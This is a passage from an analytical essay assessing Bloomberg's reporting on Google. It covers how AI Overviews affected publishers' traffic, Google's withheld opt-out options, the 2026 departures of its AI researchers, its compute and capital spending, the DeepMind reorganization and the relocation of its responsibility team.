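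They interviewed 25 publishers and people who work with publishers. Morgan McBride, who runs the home-improvement site Charleston Crafted, lost more than 70% of her traffic from Google, and her display advertising revenue fell 65% over the following year. The travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in the first few months of AI Overviews, and its owners stopped updating it when the loss reached 90%.

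Google denied that AI Overviews had harmed websites' traffic. A spokesperson said it was misleading to generalize about causes from individual examples, and that traffic also changes with the seasons, users' interests and routine updates to search.

This objection has some force because Love and Alba do not explain how they chose the 25, and owners of thriving websites had less reason to talk to them. Some of the 25 had also attended a meeting for creators at Google's headquarters in October 2024. Gisele Navarro of HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers, got her invitation after complaining publicly about Google, according to the podcast.

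The dates are a stronger reason to doubt that AI Overviews caused the early losses. McBride's traffic collapsed between March and April 2024, before the broad launch in May. Mike Hardaker, who reviews outdoor gear, told Google at the October meeting that most of the creators there had struggled for more than a year. Google had been testing AI answers during that time, but it had also been changing its rankings to remove AI-generated spam, and some creators believed those changes favored forums and big media brands. Ranking changes probably explain much of the early damage. AI Overviews are a more likely explanation for The Planet D's losses.

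Bloomberg asked the analytics firm Similarweb to examine 67 small publisher sites, at least a dozen each in fashion and lifestyle, travel, home improvement, and cooking. Traffic fell in every category, most sharply in travel. Similarweb said only that AI Overviews might have been a factor. Google replied that the sample did not capture search traffic overall, which is true of any sample this small.

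Similarweb later estimated, from data covering far more of the web, that worldwide search traffic fell 15% in a year. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites this estimate and attributes the fall to AI search. But other things changed over that year too, so the decline alone doesn't show how much of it AI summaries caused.

Navarro's internal data come closer to showing how the summaries could reduce traffic. The figures she showed Bloomberg suggested that more people were seeing HouseFresh's content in AI Overviews while fewer were clicking through to the site. An executive at the marketing company Semrush said the pattern was widespread and that AI Overviews were one of several causes. Raptive, a media company that represents 5,700 creators, expected sites to eventually lose 25% of their traffic, though it had seen a smaller effect so far. Raptive negotiates with Google for some of its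 creators, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

Google could settle much of this with its own data by comparing how often people click on links in similar searches with and without a summary. The company said AI Overviews sent more traffic to a diverse mix of publishers, but it had not released data to support this. The research firm BrightEdge found that the main beneficiaries were large sites such as Wikipedia, TripAdvisor and Google's own YouTube.

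Google's employees were more apologetic in private. At the October meeting, they told about 20 creators that their sites were just what Google wanted to show, according to people who attended. Hardaker, who had taken in $250,000 in gross revenue in 2023, said he was relying on a food bank. Pandu Nayak, Google's chief search scientist, apologized but would not guarantee that anyone's traffic would recover. Bloomberg also reviewed detailed notes of the event. The apology was not an admission that AI Overviews caused the losses, and Google said the group did not represent creators as a whole.

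At least three of the sites whose owners attended had closed by April 2025. Danny Sullivan, who organized the meeting for Google, had hoped for a "happy reunion" a year later to celebrate the sites' recovery. PPC Land's *One year after Google apologized to web creators at summit* reports that the reunion never took place.

### The choices Google withheld

Publishers could not easily protect themselves by opting out. In May 2025, Alba and Love reported on an internal document disclosed in the antitrust case, in a story NDTV carried as *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*. Chetna Bindra, a product management executive in search, wrote the document in April 2024, a month before the broad launch of AI Overviews.

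Google had considered several ways to give publishers more control. One would have let them keep their content out of AI Overviews while Google still used it for training. Another, which Google presented as the most extreme, would have let them opt out of "grounding", in which a model consults outside sources to make its answers more accurate. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) describes a slide from the case that lists six options, including doing nothing new.

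The presentation recommended adding no new controls. Google would direct publishers to an existing setting called "no snippet", which keeps a page out of AI Overviews. The setting also removes the page's ordinary summary from search results, which makes people less likely to click on it. Google's "hard red line" was that any publisher who wanted to appear in search would also have to supply content for its AI features. Bindra advised the company to "silently update" its rules with "no public announcement".

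A Google spokesperson called the document an early list of options that did not reflect "feasibility or actual decisions". That may be true of the options Google rejected, but Google did what the presentation recommended and offered publishers no new controls.

Reid testified on May 6 that if publishers could choose among AI features, Google would need a separate model for each one, which would be expensive and hard to run quickly. This is a reasonable objection to letting publishers opt out of training for one feature at a time. It is less convincing for the option that concerned only what appears in AI Overviews, because "no snippet" already kept pages out of them, evidently without requiring a new model for every publisher's choice.

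The decision was more serious because publishers unhappy with these terms had no comparable search engine to turn to. Google had more than 90% of the search market, and a federal court had ruled in 2024 that its dominance was an illegal monopoly. The Justice Department wanted the court to make Google let publishers opt out of AI training and of individual AI products without penalty.

The May story has the strongest evidence of the three on search, because anyone can check its central claims against an internal Google document. The document shows what Google considered and chose, but not how much traffic publishers would have kept if Google had given them a choice.

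### Vaswani's worry about research

Love also profiled Ashish Vaswani, the first-listed author of the transformer paper, who worried that competition among large companies was narrowing research. Bloomberg Law (2025) carried the profile on September 3 as *Ex-Googler Who Sparked AI Boom Fears Progress Is Plateauing*. It opens at a March 2024 panel on the paper in San Jose, where about 2,200 people filled the auditorium and an overflow room and another 10,000 watched online.

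Google's history gives some support to this worry. Its researchers invented the transformer and published the design for anyone to use, years before Google had a chatbot to protect from competitors. By 2023 Google had merged its two AI labs to move faster, and its executives wanted research to reach products sooner. A researcher with an idea that might take five years to produce results could reasonably expect them to be less patient.

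Progress has not plateaued since the profile appeared. In the scores that Raschka uses, no public closed model had reached 337 before September 2026, and three months later the best one scored 368. Vaswani could still be right that research has narrowed, because we can infer little from one approach's rapid gains about what the neglected ones would have produced. He had left Google and was working at a startup, Essential AI. In June 2026 Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had hired the startup's team, including Vaswani.

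Love was on leave by October 2025, so Bloomberg's coverage of Google from then until her return in 2026 is not hers.

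## Departures, computing power and spending in 2026

On June 24, 2026, Love and two Bloomberg colleagues reported that senior researchers Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were planning to leave Google for Anthropic. John Jumper had announced a move to Anthropic days earlier, and Noam Shazeer was going to OpenAI. Google was losing four prominent researchers in under two weeks to the two companies it was trying to catch.

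Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, helped lead Gemini. He had left Google once before, and according to Axios the company had paid more than $2 billion to hire him back with part of his team from the startup Character.AI. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Adler and Pritzel were less famous, but colleagues regarded both as key contributors to Gemini. Adler had an important role in AI coding, and Pritzel worked on pre-training.

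Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and neither researcher's move was official when the story appeared, as The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) pointed out. The story held up, and by August *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) listed both among the AlphaFold researchers who had followed Jumper to Anthropic.

Love was more cautious than much of the coverage that followed. "We're talking about a small number of people," she said on Bloomberg Television, adding that she and her colleagues had named only two beyond Shazeer and Jumper. She also said that few people can improve these models, so a single departure can matter. According to Love, Google replied that it has a great many other talented people.

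The Next Web blamed Jumper's exit alone for a one-day fall of roughly 6% in Alphabet's share price, which erased more than $245 billion in market value. It's hard to believe that one scientist, best known for work on proteins, was worth that much to the company. Shareholders were probably reacting to a second high-profile departure in three days and wondering who would leave next.

### The dispute over compute

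The story also revealed a dispute over compute, the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run AI models. Google had moved the compute for one of Shazeer's projects to a larger pre-training team in London shortly before he announced his departure. Love said the move seemed intended to increase collaboration, but that she and her colleagues were "still piecing it together".

She did not say that Shazeer left because of the decision. The timing makes it plausible that he resented it, but he may already have been planning to leave, and a manager who knew that would have had a good reason to give the chips to someone else.

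Google has a lot of computing power, but its cloud customers, researchers and consumer products all need it. The Next Web reported that Google's researchers had to queue for its chips while outside customers bought capacity. Anthropic was one of those customers, so a frustrated researcher could leave Google for a rival that also used its chips.

Pichai later described the priorities differently, saying in a podcast interview published on October 20 that Google DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on compute and that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) notes that he did not estimate the lost revenue or how much compute went to research. Always putting DeepMind first would not have prevented the dispute over Shazeer's project, in which one group of researchers lost compute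 to another.

### Money, morale and the Pentagon

Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained his decision when Fortune (2026) covered the departures on June 23. Fortune suggested money as the simplest explanation, though both were already very well paid. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and people who joined beforehand could hope for a large gain that Google, listed for two decades, could not easily match. Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The gains of the three researchers who went there depend on their contracts, which are not public.

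In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, published in July, half a dozen current and former employees also described frustration at being behind. One who had worked on training models said Google had neglected agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks largely by itself, because the company was racing to defend search from ChatGPT.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports much the same account from an engineer, who dated the mistake to the summer of 2025. Google announced its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had not released it by early August. A company spokesperson acknowledged that Google needed to improve in coding and agentic abilities. This makes the neglect of coding the best-supported of the employees' complaints.

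If the engineer's date is right, the trouble began almost a year before the June departures, so the departures can't have started it, but they could have made it worse. Adler worked on coding, where Google most needed to catch up, and other engineers were exhausted. One told Nolan they had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time".

Some longer-serving employees had a different complaint. A former engineer said people who joined DeepMind before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The lab had also made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The embargo made commercial sense because Google's openness with the transformer had helped its competitors, but it took away one reason academics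 had for choosing DeepMind.

Google's military work also angered employees. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In May, a group of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition. Their complaint dated from February 2025, when Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google had cited those principles in 2023 to defend its handling of Bard.

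Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June and cited the Pentagon deal as the trigger. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, traces his objections to an earlier campaign against Google's sale of cloud services to Department of Homeland Security agencies, after federal officers killed two people in January. His resignation is therefore good evidence that Google lost at least one safety researcher over its government contracts.

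It is much weaker evidence about the four researchers in Love's story. Shazeer went to OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon deal similar to Google's. The other three went to Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google's contract could have influenced them, but none of them is known to have said so. Sources told Axios that the contract often came up in exit interviews. Google denied that employees were leaving in large numbers because of the contract, or that low morale was causing the problems with its models.

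### How many people left

Google also told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. The outside data in Nolan's article on talent look worse for Google but don't contradict these claims.

The data come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, when Google merged its two AI labs, Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 of these people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. The ratio can fall if more people leave or if the company hires fewer, so Google could be right about attrition while its recruiting advantage shrank.

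Anthropic was the most common destination for people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, with 25% going there, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* cites another analysis, by the investment firm SignalFire, in which DeepMind's engineers moved to Anthropic eleven times as often as Anthropic's moved to DeepMind. Part of that gap is expected because Anthropic was much smaller for years and had fewer people to lose.

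Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialized in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but DeepMind was hiring more people than it lost. At two hires per departure, about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left, which is a net gain.

None of these figures account for seniority. A company that replaced Shazeer with two recent graduates would have a healthy ratio of hires to departures despite a serious loss of experience. The count of AlphaFold researchers is therefore more informative. By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind.

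### What Alphabet spent

Love had also reported in April 2024 that Alphabet's spending on AI was paying off. Two years later Alphabet was spending far more, and it was harder to tell whether that was still the case.

Alphabet's capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, reached $44.92 billion in the second quarter of 2026, double the amount a year earlier. The company forecast $195 billion to $205 billion for the full year. To reach even the bottom of that range, it would have to average $50 billion a quarter over the other three quarters.

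The main justification for spending this much was Google Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. The backlog had grown roughly 12%, from about $460 billion to $514 billion. Google Cloud's revenue for the quarter was $24.8 billion, up 82% from a year earlier. At that level of revenue, Google would need about five years to deliver the backlog, even if it signed no new contracts.

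Investors who trust the backlog can conclude that Google has already sold much of what it is building. Pichai's October interview supports that view. He said a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity in 2027. He also said that his choices in 2024 determined the compute available in 2026, and that companies across the industry would have preferred to plan for twice as much. If so, Alphabet's mistake around the time of Love's optimistic story was to spend too little.

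Google has to pay for data centers before it can collect on its contracts. Quarterly cloud revenue had grown by about $11 billion from a year earlier, while quarterly capital expenditure had grown by about $22 billion. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, because data centers last for years and also serve search and Gemini. But this spending had already pushed Alphabet's free cash flow below zero. Free cash flow is the cash left after running the business and paying for capital expenditure.

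Some of the customers are a risk too. Anthropic buys capacity on Google's chips, so part of the backlog probably depends on the success of a company that competes with Gemini and hires Gemini researchers. Such a customer may succeed at Google's expense, or it may struggle and be unable to pay for everything it ordered.

Alphabet's earnings beat estimates, but search revenue was slightly below expectations and the share price fell. The fall doesn't show which reading of the backlog is right. Alphabet will have to turn the contracts into revenue before the equipment it bought for them wears out or becomes obsolete.

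### The August reorganization

Pichai changed the leadership of Google DeepMind two weeks after the July results. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the changes on August 5 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Pichai and did not receive the chief executive title.

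Jeff Dean's departure became public the same day. He was leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news.

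Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google said the two moves were unconnected. The reasons for them may have been unrelated, but their effects were connected, since Kavukcuoglu was now the only Gemini co-lead still at Google.

Bloomberg interpreted the reorganization as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The Straits Times' copy of the story, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), credits only Bloomberg, so Love's authorship is unconfirmed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that, even after the 2023 merger, having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who led an important coding effort, had both moved to Mountain View earlier in 2026.

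A Google spokesperson disputed this interpretation, telling Nolan that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But the person who runs Gemini day to day now works in California and reports directly to Pichai, so the shift was real for Google's most important model. It was also gradual, as Kavukcuoglu had been taking over Gemini for some time, and one engineer called the loss of a separate chief executive a "small step" in a longer trend. Some compute went the other way, from Shazeer's project to London.

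Google's founders had wanted more speed before the reorganization. At a staff meeting in April, after Anthropic previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model, Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). In 2026, as in 2022, Google's leaders responded to a competitor's success by reorganizing staff and asking them to work faster.

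### The responsibility team

In late August, Google prepared to move about 90 people who assessed the risks of its AI from DeepMind to global affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal first reported the plan, as Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) acknowledges. Woo's evidence included an internal email and discussions on a company message board.

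The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the Journal's report, members feared losing independence and having less access to the work of Gemini's developers. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that employees worried about detecting cybersecurity threats in new models.

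Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The published statement does not cover whether the team would keep its access to unreleased models, the employees' most concrete concern.

Google's earlier reasoning supports the employees. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the company moved responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind in April 2024 so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 2024 and 2026 teams may have different members, but the argument for keeping them close to model development applies to both.

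Reviewers might be more independent outside the lab, because Kavukcuoglu is under pressure to release models quickly and people who answer to him might find it difficult to recommend a delay. But a lobbying division is an odd place to put them, since its job is to defend the company's interests before governments. If testers found that a model made it easier to build a biological weapon, their new managers would also be trying to persuade lawmakers that Google's models were safe.

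In 2023, the head of the responsible innovation group could change her reviewers' findings on Bard before senior executives saw them. On the evidence so far, the 2026 move is less serious, because nobody has reported that global affairs altered or suppressed a finding. Whether it weakens safety work depends on details Google has not disclosed, especially how early the team sees a new model and whether it can take a disagreement above its managers.

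### Google's standing in the fall

The summer's coverage described Google as a company in decline, and the rankings supported that description. In August Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. But he thought Google could do very well without the best model, because it has its own chips, cloud business and popular products.

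Google was back in front within three months. In late October, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. By November 17, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, but Google had shown that it could still build a leading model.

Gemini 4 also did well on accuracy, an old worry at Google. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though the models did not all run at the same effort setting.

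The departures may have harmed Google even if Gemini 4 shows no sign of it. Google said in the summer that it had already begun training the model, so some of the people who left in June may have contributed to it. If losing them slowed Google down, the effect is more likely to appear in later models.

The departures continued and spread beyond researchers. In October, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* that Google's head of data-center design had also joined Anthropic. Google was then in the middle of the most expensive building program in its history.
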